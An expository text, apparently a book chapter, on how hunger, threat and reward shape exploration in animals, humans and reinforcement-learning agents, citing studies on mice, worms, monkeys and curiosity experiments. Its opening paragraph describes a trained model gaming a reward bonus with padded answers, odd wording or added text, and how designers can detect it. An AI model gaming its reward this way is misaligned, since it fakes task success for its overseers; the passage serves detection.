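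General benchmarks should cover abilities that the training reward doesn't measure, such as factual knowledge and following instructions. The designer should run them at several points during training to catch any decline before training ends.

A person should also read the answers that earned the highest bonus, along with a random sample for comparison. The geometry answer with its added self-assessment would have passed an automatic check of the result, but a reader would have spotted the padding. If the top answers mostly contain odd wording, other languages or text after the solution, the designer should change what the bonus measures, because lowering its weight would only reduce the reward for the same exploit.

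## How hunger, threat and energy reserves regulate exploration in animals

A wild animal has to explore without starving or meeting a predator, and unlike a game-playing agent, it can't start over after it dies. In experiments on mice and worms, hungry animals often explore more than well-fed ones, and they take more risks. These results don't fit Robert White's 1959 account, which suggests that needs such as hunger come first and curiosity fills the time left over.

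### The trade-off between starvation and predation

An animal that stays in its burrow is safe but burns energy. If it goes out, it may find food or meet a predator. Behavioural ecologists study this choice with state-dependent models, in which the best action depends on the animal's reserves as well as its surroundings. Alasdair Houston and John McNamara did much to develop these models.

Suppose an animal needs one good meal to get through a lean spell. A familiar, safe patch provides a meal on 20% of days. An unfamiliar patch seems to offer a 60% chance, but on each visit there is a 5% chance that a predator kills the animal before it eats. If V(n) is the best possible chance of survival with n days of reserves, and V(0) = 0, the two choices are worth

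familiar patch: 0.2 + 0.8 × V(n − 1)

unfamiliar patch: 0.95 × [0.6 + 0.4 × V(n − 1)]

| Days of reserves | Survival if it tries the familiar patch today | Survival if it tries the unfamiliar patch today | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.570 | Unfamiliar |
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.787 | Unfamiliar |
| 3 | 0.829 | 0.869 | Unfamiliar |
| 4 | 0.895 | 0.900 | Unfamiliar |
| 5 | 0.920 | 0.912 | Familiar |
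| 10 | 0.974 | 0.938 | Familiar |

The patch and the 5% predator risk are the same in every row, but each extra day of reserves gives the animal another chance to find food safely. With five or more days of reserves, the unfamiliar patch is no longer worth the danger.

*Fatness and fitness* (Higginson, McNamara and Houston, 2016) uses a computer to solve a more realistic model. At each step, the animal either rests in a safe refuge or forages, with a 40% chance of finding food and a 1 in 10,000 chance of being attacked. It starves if its reserves reach zero, and an attack is three times as likely to kill it at maximum reserves as at none, because fat slows it down. The best strategy is to forage when reserves are at 19 units or fewer and rest when they are higher.

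Setting the threshold too low harms the animal far more than setting it too high, because the risk of a fatal run of bad luck rises steeply as reserves fall. Starvation causes only a small share of the deaths in the model, but the risk of it strongly shapes the animal's behaviour. A biologist who only counted causes of death would miss this influence and conclude that predators matter most.

If moving between the refuge and the feeding ground is itself dangerous, the best strategy has two thresholds for energy reserves. The animal starts foraging when its reserves fall to the lower threshold and continues until they reach the upper one, so it makes fewer crossings.

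An animal with larger reserves also has more to lose if it is killed. Reinhardt (2002), in *Asset protection in juvenile salmon*, describes Colin Clark's principle that animals should avoid predators more as they build up assets that will help them reproduce, but should generally accept more risk later in the foraging season. Suppose a risky meal would add 0.5 to an animal's expected number of offspring but carries a 5% chance of death. For an animal that would otherwise average two offspring, the expected loss is 0.1, so the meal is worth the risk. For one that would otherwise average 20, the expected loss is 1.0, so it should avoid the meal.

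An animal with low energy reserves takes risks, finds food and becomes cautious again, so its boldness is usually temporary. *Recent models for adaptive personality differences* describes an exception for animals that forage in pairs. In one model, the leaner partner always leaves the refuge first and returns last, yet stays the leaner of the two.

An animal can also use its hunger to estimate how much food is around, because low reserves probably mean it has been living through a bad period. *Trust your gut* modelled an environment that switches between good and bad conditions, and found that relying on reserves in this way works almost as well as ideal Bayesian learning.

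These models concern food and survival, with no separate reward for novelty. They show when a risky place is worth entering, but not that real animals follow the best strategy, though some field and laboratory observations fit the general idea. According to *The ecology of human fear*, ground squirrels sometimes eat food on the spot and sometimes carry it to the safety of a tree, and they are more willing to carry it when the tree is close. Hungry *Pardosa milvina* spiders eat as much under threat from a predator as without one. But hungry sticklebacks change how they feed so that they can keep watching for predators, which means that hunger doesn't simply eliminate caution.

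### Hungry mice and an unfamiliar object

Kamath, Lodder and colleagues (2025), in *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling*, tested how hunger changes exploration when there is no food to find. They kept one group of mice hungry, at 80–90% of their normal weight, and let a sated group eat freely. Each mouse had two days to get used to an empty arena about 60 cm across. On the third day, the team put a toy building block in the arena.

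The nine hungry mice spent more time near the block than the eight sated ones. They also spent a larger share of that time with their tails closer to the block than their noses, which the team treats as a sign of reduced caution. The two groups did not clearly differ in how often they approached the block, so the extra time came mainly from longer visits.

Hunger also made the mice's movements more predictable, with or without the block. The team compares this to a systematic search, such as walking in a spiral. The hungry mice explored the block more while moving less randomly, whereas designers often try to increase an agent's exploration by making its actions more random.

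A second experiment added food and a threat. The team trained mice to leave a shelter and collect drops of a sweet, high-calorie drink, then let half of them eat overnight. As before, there were nine hungry and eight sated mice. On the test day, a large velociraptor mask lunged with a loud noise whenever a mouse moved more than 30 cm from the shelter. The mask always stopped short of the drink, so the mice could reach the drops safely. Hungry mice collected more drops, and did so sooner, than sated mice, which collected almost nothing. This shows that hungry mice tolerate more threat, but it's weaker evidence about curiosity, because they also have more to gain from the drink.

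Dopamine is a chemical messenger best known for its role in reward, but in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, it appears to track threats. Kamath and colleagues measured it there in ten hungry and eight sated mice. Dopamine rose as a mouse began to back away from the block, and on average it rose less in hungry mice. The two groups had similar responses on the first few visits, but the responses faded faster in the hungry group.

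To test whether this difference affects behaviour, the team used light to stimulate the relevant dopamine neurons in nine hungry mice whenever they came within 7 cm of the block. The strength of the stimulation matched the response to a mild foot shock. These mice spent less time near the block than nine hungry controls and exposed their tails less. They ate as much as the controls afterwards, so the stimulation hadn't simply made them less hungry.

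**Switching hunger on and off.** Fasting activates AgRP neurons, a group of cells in the hypothalamus. The team gave mice engineered receptors that let a drug activate or inhibit these cells. Activating them made 13 sated mice eat more and explore the block for longer than 12 sated controls. Inhibiting them made eight hungry mice explore it for less time than six hungry controls.

| Comparison | Group sizes | Time near the block | Tail exposure | Number of approaches | Dopamine on retreat |
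|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry mice against sated mice | 9 and 8 | Higher | Higher | No clear difference | Lower (10 and 8 mice) |
| Dopamine stimulation in hungry mice against hungry controls | 9 and 9 | Lower | Lower | – | Higher by design |
| Active hunger neurons in sated mice against sated controls | 13 and 12 | Higher | Higher | No clear difference | Lower (7 and 5 mice) |
| Inhibited hunger neurons in hungry mice against hungry controls | 8 and 6 | Lower | Lower | Lower | Higher |

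The experiments that changed the neurons' activity are the strongest part of the study, since the effects run in both directions and the experimenters didn't know which mice belonged to which group. In the feeding comparisons, they did know which mice were hungry. Inhibiting the hunger neurons reduced exploration but not eating, which doesn't fit neatly with the other results. The team suggests the drug was too weak to overcome the strong drive to eat after a fast.

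The study also doesn't show that this pathway explains the whole effect of hunger. More dopamine made hungry mice more cautious, but other circuits also affect anxiety and pain during hunger.

If the mouse weighs its interest in the block against its fear of it, the dopamine data suggest that hunger reduces the fear rather than raising the bonus weight λ. Either change would lead to more exploration of the block. For a novel object that poses no apparent threat, less fear should make little difference, while a higher λ should still increase exploration.

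When there is food to smell, hunger directs mice's exploration towards it without making them more active in general. In *Acute Fasting Modulates Food-Seeking Behavior and Neural Signaling in the Piriform Cortex*, Ngo, Li and colleagues (2022) hid a food pellet in one of nine tubes. Mice that had fasted for 24 hours spent 30% of their exploration time at the tube with the food, compared with 15% for sated mice, but the two groups travelled about the same distance.

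### Cautious approach as risk assessment

Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022), in *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, filmed 26 mice as they encountered a new object. At first, every mouse approached nose first, with its tail behind it, and then backed away. When software divided the mice's movement into short, repeated units, a cautious approach led straight into a cautious retreat about 71% of the time. The mouse appears to decide to retreat before it reaches the object, which fits the idea that it is gathering information about a possible danger. After this stage, some mice relaxed and exposed their tails, while others stayed away.

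The team then tested two kinds of novelty separately. Nine mice met an object they had never seen, and nine met a familiar object in an unexpected place. Both groups approached cautiously at first, but the mice with the familiar object relaxed quickly and spent more time near it. This means that an object only has to be unexpected to trigger cautious inspection, but mice take longer to relax if it is also unfamiliar.

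Akiti and colleagues also destroyed the dopamine neurons that project to the tail of the striatum in 17 mice. These mice still began cautiously, but they later exposed their tails more often than 17 control mice did. In a separate group of 15 intact mice, those with larger dopamine responses spent less time near the object.

To explain these differences, the team used a model that learns to predict threat the way an ordinary agent learns to predict reward. In the model, the mouse starts by guessing how dangerous the object is from how striking it looks. The paper calls this guess a shaping bonus, after the potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues, which amounts to a choice of starting values.

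A simplified version uses two estimates of threat, one at the object, which starts at 1, and one a short distance away, which starts at 0. On each visit, the nearby estimate moves a fifth of the way towards the estimate at the object, which itself moves a fifth of the way towards zero because nothing bad happens. Over five visits, the nearby estimate goes 0.20, 0.32, 0.38, 0.41, 0.41, and then it falls. If the mouse stays away only when the nearby estimate is above 0.5, it keeps visiting and eventually learns that the object is harmless.

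A mouse that starts at 1.5 has nearby estimates of 0.30, 0.48 and 0.58. After the third visit it stays away, so it gets no more evidence, remains afraid and never learns that it overestimated the danger. An agent that overestimates the reward in a new place does learn of its error, because it goes there.

This could also explain part of the effect of hunger. In Kamath and colleagues' hungry mice, the dopamine response started at about the same level but faded faster. As an illustration, if the estimate at the object falls by two-fifths per visit instead of one-fifth, a mouse whose estimate starts at 1.5 reaches a peak of only 0.44 nearby and keeps exploring. However, Akiti and colleagues found that another model, in which dopamine promotes inspection of striking objects, can produce similar behaviour.

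A curiosity bonus treats novelty as a kind of reward, but in mice the dopamine response to novelty seems to depend on the brain region. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* (Menegas, Babayan and colleagues, 2017) found strong dopamine responses to new cues in the tail of the striatum. In the ventral striatum, where dopamine responded to reward, new cues caused no response until the mice had learned to associate them with a reward.

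### Hungry worms at a copper barrier

Hunger changes risk-taking even in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. In *Intestine-to-neuronal signaling alters risk-taking behaviors in food-deprived Caenorhabditis elegans*, Matty, Lau and colleagues (2022) put 100 to 200 worms on a plate with a strip of toxic copper between them and a food-like smell. Only about 20% of well-fed worms crossed. More crossed after two hours without food, and the effect peaked at three hours. After at least three hours back on food, the worms were as cautious as before.

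The change came before any measurable loss of fat. Matty and colleagues detected fat loss after six hours but not after three, so the worms were responding to the absence of food rather than to depleted reserves. The team traced the effect to a signal from the intestine, probably an insulin-like molecule that acts on the neurons.

Hungry worms crossed the copper barrier more often than well-fed ones, even with no smell on the other side, and they weren't moving faster. In most tests with barriers of sugar, salt or bitter quinine, they crossed no more readily than well-fed worms. The most likely explanation is that hunger made them less sensitive to copper in particular, rather than bolder in general. Crossing a barrier isn't the same as curiosity, but the experiment shows that a very small nervous system can link risk-taking to food.

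### Monkeys that pay for early information

Animals sometimes put curiosity ahead of their needs. In *Orbitofrontal Cortex Uses Distinct Codes for Different Choice Attributes in Decisions Motivated by Curiosity*, Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015) let monkeys choose between two gambles for a drink. One gamble came with a signal that immediately revealed whether the monkey had won, while the other came with an uninformative signal, so the monkey had to wait to find out. Knowing early couldn't change the result, yet the monkeys often chose the informative gamble even when it offered less to drink.

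This resembles distraction in a learning agent, because the monkeys gave up task reward for information they couldn't use. They may do so because early information is usually useful in the wild, where a general preference for it works well enough. Needs could still have an influence, since a thirstier monkey might give up less reward for information.

The monkeys traded off information against drink, as if they were adding the two into a single reward. But neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in evaluating options, tended to represent the two separately. This is roughly similar to RND, which estimates the values of the bonus and the task reward separately.

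### Comparison with a fixed bonus weight

In the example with the two patches, a fixed bonus can lower the animal's chance of survival. Suppose a designer adds 0.03, on the same scale as survival, for trying the unfamiliar patch today. A hungry animal, with one to four days of reserves, already goes there, so the bonus changes nothing. With five to eight days of reserves, the animal goes there only because of the bonus, which lowers its chance of survival (from 0.959 to 0.931 at eight days).

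| | Animals in these studies | Agent with a fixed bonus weight |
|---|---|---|
| What depends on internal state | Tolerance of threat, and how much exploration food attracts | Not the weight, although the policy can respond to reserves that the agent observes |
| What the individual learns | Whether a particular object is dangerous | The policy, the value estimates and the model behind the bonus |
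| What is in place beforehand | The link from hunger to caution and, probably, the first guess about a striking object | The bonus formula, λ and the discount factor |

Methods that adjust λ during training come closer to how animals regulate exploration, but they usually base the adjustment on the agent's progress on the task rather than on how close it is to running out of a resource.

The comparison fails in two ways. An agent with a fixed λ can still learn the whole pattern in the patch table if it observes its reserves and earns task reward for surviving. Also, biologists measure how long a mouse spends near a toy, which depends on interest, fear and the hope of food, so they haven't measured anything like λ.

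Natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, while a designer may want an agent to finish a maze or solve an equation, where staying alive is irrelevant. The way evolution has tuned exploration also isn't necessarily good for an individual animal. The mouse that never returns to a harmless object and the monkey that gives up reward for information it can't use are both following tendencies that probably worked on average for their ancestors.

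### Artificial agents with limited energy

A few artificial agents change their priorities as their energy runs down. In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) train one network to act for any given balance between energy, achievement and safety. They then freeze it and train a second network to choose the balance at each step, rewarding it only for a high-level goal such as long-term survival.

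For example, suppose recharging is worth 1 for energy and 0 for achievement, and exploring is worth 0.1 for energy and 0.8 for achievement. With weights of 0.7 for energy and 0.3 for achievement, recharging scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.31. With weights of 0.2 for energy and 0.8 for achievement, exploring scores higher, at 0.66 to 0.20.

In the team's own small grid worlds, this agent survived longer than the agents they tested with fixed or hand-written priorities. It prioritised energy early on and turned to achievement when it could no longer recharge, which resembles Clark's prediction that animals take more risks late in the season. The agent can only choose among behaviours that the frozen network already knows. Its three goals don't include a curiosity bonus, so the result supports making priorities depend on internal state but doesn't yet show that regulating curiosity this way works.

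Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, built simulated agents that search for a hidden target. As the battery runs down, a growing penalty discourages inefficient movement, so a low battery makes these agents more economical, whereas hunger made the mice bolder. The difference makes sense because a mouse may find food by exploring, but searching doesn't recharge a drone's battery. If the unfamiliar patch in the earlier example held no food, visiting it would lower the animal's chance of survival at every level of reserves. A designer who copies hunger from biology therefore has to check whether exploration can replenish the resource that is running low.

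Needs can also produce exploration without a bonus. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares a single network that handles several bodily needs with separate learners, one for each need. The agent with separate learners needed very little externally imposed exploration, probably because the most urgent need keeps changing, which sends the agent to different places.

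*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints (2025)* studies a more general case, in which an agent has a budget and must stop permanently when the budget reaches zero. The agent then loses all future rewards, so its budget affects which risks are worth taking even if the designer's reward doesn't include survival.

The closest proposal to a hungry, curious agent is Belikov's test environment, in which he has not yet reported any experiments. It is meant to stop what he calls "camping on a toy". For instance, an agent rewarded for information about the current state of the world could throw a die forever and earn ln 6, or about 1.79 nats, on every throw. In Belikov's environment, every action uses energy, and low energy makes the agent's movements weaker and noisier. Eating earns no reward in itself, but an agent that never eats gradually loses control of its body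 and so its ability to play.

Whether this works probably depends on the bonus. It should work with a bonus for control over the environment, which falls as the agent weakens. A prediction-error bonus might instead rise as the agent starves. In one version of the proposal, the noise in the agent's movements grows from 0.69 at half energy to 2.3 at a tenth if the designer sets no lower limit, so the agent's own body would become a noisy TV. Belikov plans to compare agents with and without the effect of energy on their actions, which would test this directly.

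## When human curiosity costs money, comfort or safety

People also give up money, time and comfort to learn things they can't use, as the thirsty monkeys gave up part of their drink to learn the outcome of a gamble early. In laboratory experiments, people wander among random images when they could be collecting a reward, click pens that may shock them, and pay to find out how much more they could have won. These experiments leave little doubt that people do this, but they don't establish why.

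### A maze of images with a random region

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, put volunteers in a situation much like the noisy-TV problem. Each place in their maze was an image on a screen, and the participant moved by clicking one of three disks below it. The maze had 61 images:

- Six images formed a path to the goals. On each of them, one disk led a step forward and another led to a trap.
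- Two images were traps, and the only way out led back to the start of the path.
- Fifty images made up a random region. One disk on the fourth image of the path led to any of the 50 with equal probability. Inside the region, one disk always led back to the path and the other two led to another random image.
- Three images were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs.

Participants knew what the three goals were worth but not how to reach them. They had to reach a goal five times, earning its value each time. The path led to the same goal practically every time, since the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in 100 million. This goal was worth 2, 3 or 4 francs, assigned at random to each participant. After the first round, participants who had found 4 francs had nothing better to look for, while those who had found 2 francs had good reason to keep searching. Because nobody ever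 found a second goal, exploring took time but did not reduce participants' pay.

The team analysed 57 people: 21 with the 2-franc goal, 19 with the 3-franc goal and 17 with the 4-franc goal. From the second round on, they could have reached the known goal in six clicks or fewer, but many went back to the random region. People whose goal was worth less took more clicks and spent more of their time in that region (both correlations were about −0.5). Some people who had found the 4-franc goal also kept going back.

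The 2-franc group searched for about as long in the fifth round as in the second. The evidence for this is modest, because the data were only 3.7 times as likely without a trend as with one.

The team also excluded four people who took more than three times their group's average number of clicks, assuming they weren't paying attention. Three of the four were in the 4-franc group. If they were curious instead, people with nothing to gain explored more than the published results suggest, and the hope of a better reward mattered less.

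Getting lost probably doesn't explain the detours. After the fifth round, participants drew a map of the maze, and 30 of the 57 got the whole path right. But they may not have known the way yet at the start of the second round.

### Comparing novelty, surprise and information gain

To find out what drew people to the random region, the team fitted four models to their clicks. Each model learned separate values for money and for curiosity, then chose actions by a weighted sum of the two. The curiosity reward was surprise, information gain, novelty or nothing at all. Novelty depended on how large a share of all visits an image had received:

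novelty = −ln(this image's share of all visits so far)

Suppose a participant has made 200 moves, half among the eight path and trap images and half in the random region. Each path or trap image has had 12.5 visits on average, or 6.25% of the total, so its novelty is 2.8. Each random image has had two visits, or 1%, so its novelty is 4.6. After 2,000 moves in the same proportions, both values are unchanged, because novelty depends only on an image's share of visits. The ordinary count bonus for a random image, 1/√N, would fall from 0.71 to 0.22 over the same period. Surprise also stays high in the random region, as with the 50-image TV, while information gain shrinks.

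Novelty was the best explanation of behaviour for most participants, overall and within each of the three groups. Information gain came second. The novelty model predicted more than 40% of clicks in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. It also came closest to reproducing 43 summary statistics of the group's behaviour.

Modirshanechi and colleagues describe the three models with a curiosity reward, which had 27 adjustable parameters each, as tools for summarising data. They say they can't confidently claim that the novelty model reflects how people actually think. They also let the weights on money and curiosity differ between the three groups, which builds a link between optimism and exploration into the model, so the evidence for that link comes from the clicks rather than the model.

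In a maze without a random region, the same attraction to novelty is useful. Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, gave 12 people a maze of ten images and a goal, where clicking a given disk always led to the same place. Participants found the goal after 118 clicks on average, while random clicking would have taken about 10,000. They had seen the images near the goal least, so looking for novelty led them towards it.

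### Do people follow learning progress?

Two other studies suggest that people prefer activities at which they are improving, which should steer them away from noise. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) let 382 people choose among four families of cartoon monsters for 250 turns. On each turn, the participant guessed which of two foods a monster liked and immediately learned the answer. Three families followed rules of increasing difficulty, and in the fourth the answer was random.

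The team modelled the appeal of each family as

appeal = w₁ × share of recent guesses correct + w₂ × recent change in that share

where the second term is learning progress and w₁ and w₂ are weights fitted to each person. This model beat versions with only one of the two terms for more than 70% of participants. Among people guided mainly by progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those guided mainly by their error rate.

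But the random family attracted people too. Half of the participants had been told to learn as much as they could for a test, and they spent 37% of their turns on the random family, compared with 25% under an even split. The other participants spent 23%. The instructed group tended to choose whatever they got wrong most often, but practice can't improve anyone's guesses when the answers are random.

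Some of them may also have mistaken luck for progress. The model measured progress by comparing the earlier and later parts of the last 15 guesses. If one part has seven guesses and the other eight, chance alone typically makes the two scores for the random family differ by about 26 percentage points.

In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022), 55 students guessed where one of three characters would reappear from behind a hedge. They earned nothing for a correct guess and could switch characters whenever they liked. When their learning progress was one standard deviation higher, they were about 12% less likely to leave a character. When they did switch, a similar increase in novelty multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 2.4, while an increase in expected progress multiplied them by 1.3.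 Novelty mattered less as the game went on. Students didn't improve at predicting the noisiest character, and they liked it least.

Differences between the tasks could explain much of the apparent conflict with the 2025 maze study. The monster and hedge games gave feedback after every guess, so people could see whether they were improving, but the maze gave no sign of progress before the goal. The games also had only three or four options, so their novelty ran out quickly, and Ten's team made everyone practise 15 times with each family before the free choices began. The maze had 50 random images and two undiscovered goals, which gave people a reason to look around.

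People may follow progress when they can see it and novelty when they can't, but none of these experiments tested this directly. Researchers could test it by showing people in the maze a running score for how well they predict the next image. If people still preferred the random region after the score stopped improving, progress would be a poor explanation for their choice. The answer may also depend on how researchers define progress. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) proposes a measure that ignores whether performance got better or worse, and calls for new experiments to tell the competing versions apart.

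### Risking shocks to find out

In the best-known demonstration of painful curiosity, *The Pandora Effect* (2016), Hsee and Ruan left students alone with pens that were supposedly left over from an earlier experiment. Some of the pens gave an electric shock when clicked. For one group, red stickers marked five pens that would shock and green stickers five that wouldn't. The other group saw ten pens with yellow stickers and knew only that some would shock. Each group had 27 students, according to Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good*.

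Students with the yellow pens clicked about five of them on average, while the others clicked about one green pen and two red ones, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*. Both groups were equally bored, which helps to rule out boredom as the reason for the difference. The extra pain was probably slight, though. If half the yellow pens were live, five clicks gave about 2.5 shocks, compared with two in the other group.

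In another experiment, students could click 48 buttons, each of which played the sound of either running water or fingernails on a chalkboard. They clicked about 39 buttons when most labels hid the sound, and about 28 when most labels identified it. Those who clicked more felt worse afterwards.

Even the students who knew what each pen would do preferred live pens to harmless ones, so they may have been curious about the shock itself. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* supports this idea. Fewer people shocked themselves while left alone to think if they had already been able to try every intensity. Many said in interviews that they had been curious, for example about how two shocks would differ. But participants showed no clear preference for a shock of random strength, which they might have preferred if they mainly wanted to resolve uncertainty.

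In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) compared curiosity with appetite. On each trial, participants watched a magic trick or saw a picture of food. A wheel of fortune then showed their chance of winning a gamble, from 17% to 83%. If they gambled and won, they might learn the secret of the trick or get the food after the experiment. If they lost, they could expect an electric shock. They could also decline the gamble, giving up the chance of a prize to avoid the risk of a shock.

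In the first experiment, 32 people gambled less often as the risk of a shock rose, and more often when they were more curious about the secret of a magic trick or wanted the food more. A one-unit increase in rating multiplied the odds of gambling by 3.2 for magic tricks and 3.1 for food. The two ratings measure different things, so the similar numbers don't mean that people wanted the secrets as much as the food. In later brain-scanning experiments with 61 people, the food ratings predicted choices more strongly than the curiosity ratings did.

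### Paying to learn what one missed

FitzGibbon, Komiya and Murayama (2021), in *The Lure of Counterfactual Curiosity*, studied information that usually makes people feel worse. Participants decided how many times to pump up a balloon, from 1 to 12. They earned points for every pump, but lost them all if the balloon passed a hidden limit and burst. Participants were told that the computer picked a new random limit between 0 and 12 for each balloon. After each round they could ask to see the limit. When the balloon had survived, those who asked nearly always learned that they could have earned more.

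The team ran five versions with different costs, then a replication with a single round for real money. Participants in the replication knew that no more rounds would follow, and only the 216 whose balloon survived could ask to see the limit.

| Cost of seeing the limit | People | How often they looked after a successful round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 67% |
| 5 points | 30 | 18% |
| Rapid key presses, points not worth money | 30 | 56% |
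| Rapid key presses, points worth money | 30 | 46% |
| 5-second wait | 30 | 44% |
| 30-second wait, single round | 216 | 71% |

The charge of 5 points was small. Five pumps at a typical 50 points each earned 250 points, so the information cost about 2% of that, yet far fewer people wanted it than when it was free. (Some of the difference may come from the participants, since the free version used students and the paid one used people recruited online.)

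People felt worse after looking, and the more they had missed out on, the worse they felt. In the single-round replication, mood fell by 113 points among those who looked and by 21 among those who didn't. In the longer games, people who felt worse took more risk on the next balloon, but the extra risk didn't help them on average.

Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, repeated the game with 38 people in a brain scanner and a wait of up to six seconds. Participants chose to see the balloon's limit after 52% of successful rounds, more often when each pump was worth more and less often when the wait was longer. A balloon's limit is more uncertain after three successful pumps than after nine, so people who simply wanted to reduce uncertainty should have looked more often after fewer pumps, but the number of pumps made no clear difference.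 The team suggests that people may have wanted to check whether their choice had been reasonable.

### Why people pay for information they can't use

People may value knowing for its own sake and weigh it against other things they want, as an agent does when it adds a curiosity bonus to its task reward. The gambles for magic tricks fit this well, and so does the drop in demand for the balloon's limit when learning it meant giving up points. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) reports that people are no less curious when they expect an answer to take more effort, so having to give something up may stop them from acting on their curiosity without reducing it.

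A researcher can use this explanation to account for any choice afterwards by saying that the person must have valued the information enough. Testing it therefore requires a separate measure of curiosity, such as the ratings in the magic-trick study. If the ratings didn't predict choices, or if people ignored what they had to give up or risk, that would count against the explanation. One of Hsee and Ruan's experiments already counts somewhat against it. People could click on obscured pictures to reveal unpleasant insects, and they clicked less and felt happier when they first had to predict how they would feel. If they had wanted to see the insects enough to accept the unpleasantness, making that prediction shouldn't have made much difference.

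Another explanation is that people apply a rule that is usually helpful even where it doesn't help. Looking for novelty helped people find the goal quickly in the 2021 maze but wasted their time in the 2025 one. Outside the laboratory, people face many decisions more than once, so learning what they missed can improve the next choice. *Counterfactual curiosity* (Fitzgibbon and Murayama, 2022) includes this long-term usefulness among several motives for wanting to know what might have been.

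In the balloon game, participants had almost nothing to gain from seeing the limit. With a limit between 0 and 12, pumping n times earns the points for n(13 − n)/13 pumps on average. Participants averaged about five pumps, which earns 3.08, while the best choice, six or seven, earns 3.23. FitzGibbon and colleagues also simulated players who adjusted their pumping after each round. Seeing the limit earned these players at most 0.014 points more per round than seeing only whether the balloon had burst.

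In the single-round version, 71% of people looked even though there was no next round, so they probably weren't looking because they had worked out that the information would be useful. They may still have looked out of habit, since a habit would continue even where it was useless. Evidence against the habit explanation would have to come from ordinary life, such as finding that people are just as eager for kinds of information that rarely improve their decisions as for kinds that often do. These experiments didn't measure that.

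People might also underestimate the risk of a shock when they are curious, or fail to foresee how bad they will feel. Lau's team tested the first possibility in 2020 with 29 more people, who estimated their chance of winning before they decided whether to gamble. Curiosity had no detectable effect on these estimates. For magic tricks, the data were about 175 times as likely under a model without such an effect as under one with it.

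The evidence is mixed on whether people look because they misjudge how they will feel. The insect experiment suggests that people often don't think about how they will feel until someone asks. But participants in the longer balloon games had 60 rounds to learn that looking made them feel worse, and many kept looking. The clearest evidence against misjudgement would be people who correctly predict how bad they will feel and look anyway, but the balloon experiments didn't collect such predictions.

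The last explanation is optimism about finding something better, which at first makes the 2-franc group's behaviour look sensible. Someone who found the 4-franc goal in the second round and returned to it each time would have earned 8 francs more over the remaining four rounds. Samuel Gershman and Yael Niv argued in 2015 that people judge an untried option by how good other options in the same environment have been. If they are right, a bias towards novelty is partly a learned expectation and should weaken where most options turn out badly.

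Optimism can't explain all of these results. Some people in the 4-franc group kept exploring even though, if they believed the instructions, they knew there was nothing better to find. The 2-franc group's hopes should have faded as the search kept failing, yet they searched for just as long in the last round. In the single-round balloon game, people had already won their money and couldn't win more.

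No single explanation fits all the results. Optimism seems to affect how much people explore when a better reward might exist, but when looking can't change what they get, they must be looking out of a wish to know or a habit of finding out.

### From the laboratory to daily life

Modirshanechi and colleagues compare their random region to endless scrolling on social media. In both cases, a click brings something new and unpredictable, and people keep clicking even though they know of something more rewarding to do. The 4-franc group's behavior is the closest match to scrolling. The paper also suggests that its findings may help explain analysis paralysis, in which people keep gathering information instead of deciding.

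The comparison with social media is reasonable as a hypothesis, but the experiment didn't measure anyone's use of it. The maze had 50 fixed images, while a social media platform supplies endless new videos chosen to suit the user. A video can also be funny or useful, or come from a friend, so time spent scrolling isn't necessarily wasted. The participants were mostly young adults recruited through a university website, and they had already set time aside for an experiment.

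Curiosity did participants little harm in any of these experiments. They lost a few points or some minutes, briefly felt regret, or risked a shock that they could expect to be safe. People who accept such a shock to learn a magician's secret might refuse a real chance of injury. Demand dropped steeply at a charge of 5 points, which suggests that even a small loss can discourage many people.

Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* quotes Hsee asking whether scientists sometimes pursue research on new weapons of mass destruction just to satisfy their curiosity, without enough attention to the risks. We can't tell from the pen-clicking experiment, which measured what students do on impulse when they have nothing else to do. Weapons research takes years of planning and involves institutions, money and rivals.

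A better test of everyday harm would follow the same people outside the laboratory. Researchers could record how long each person stays in the random region after finding the best goal, then compare this with phone records of how long they scroll and with whether they later think that time was well spent. If the people who stayed longest in the random region weren't the ones who scrolled longest or regretted it most, the maze results would be weak evidence about scrolling.
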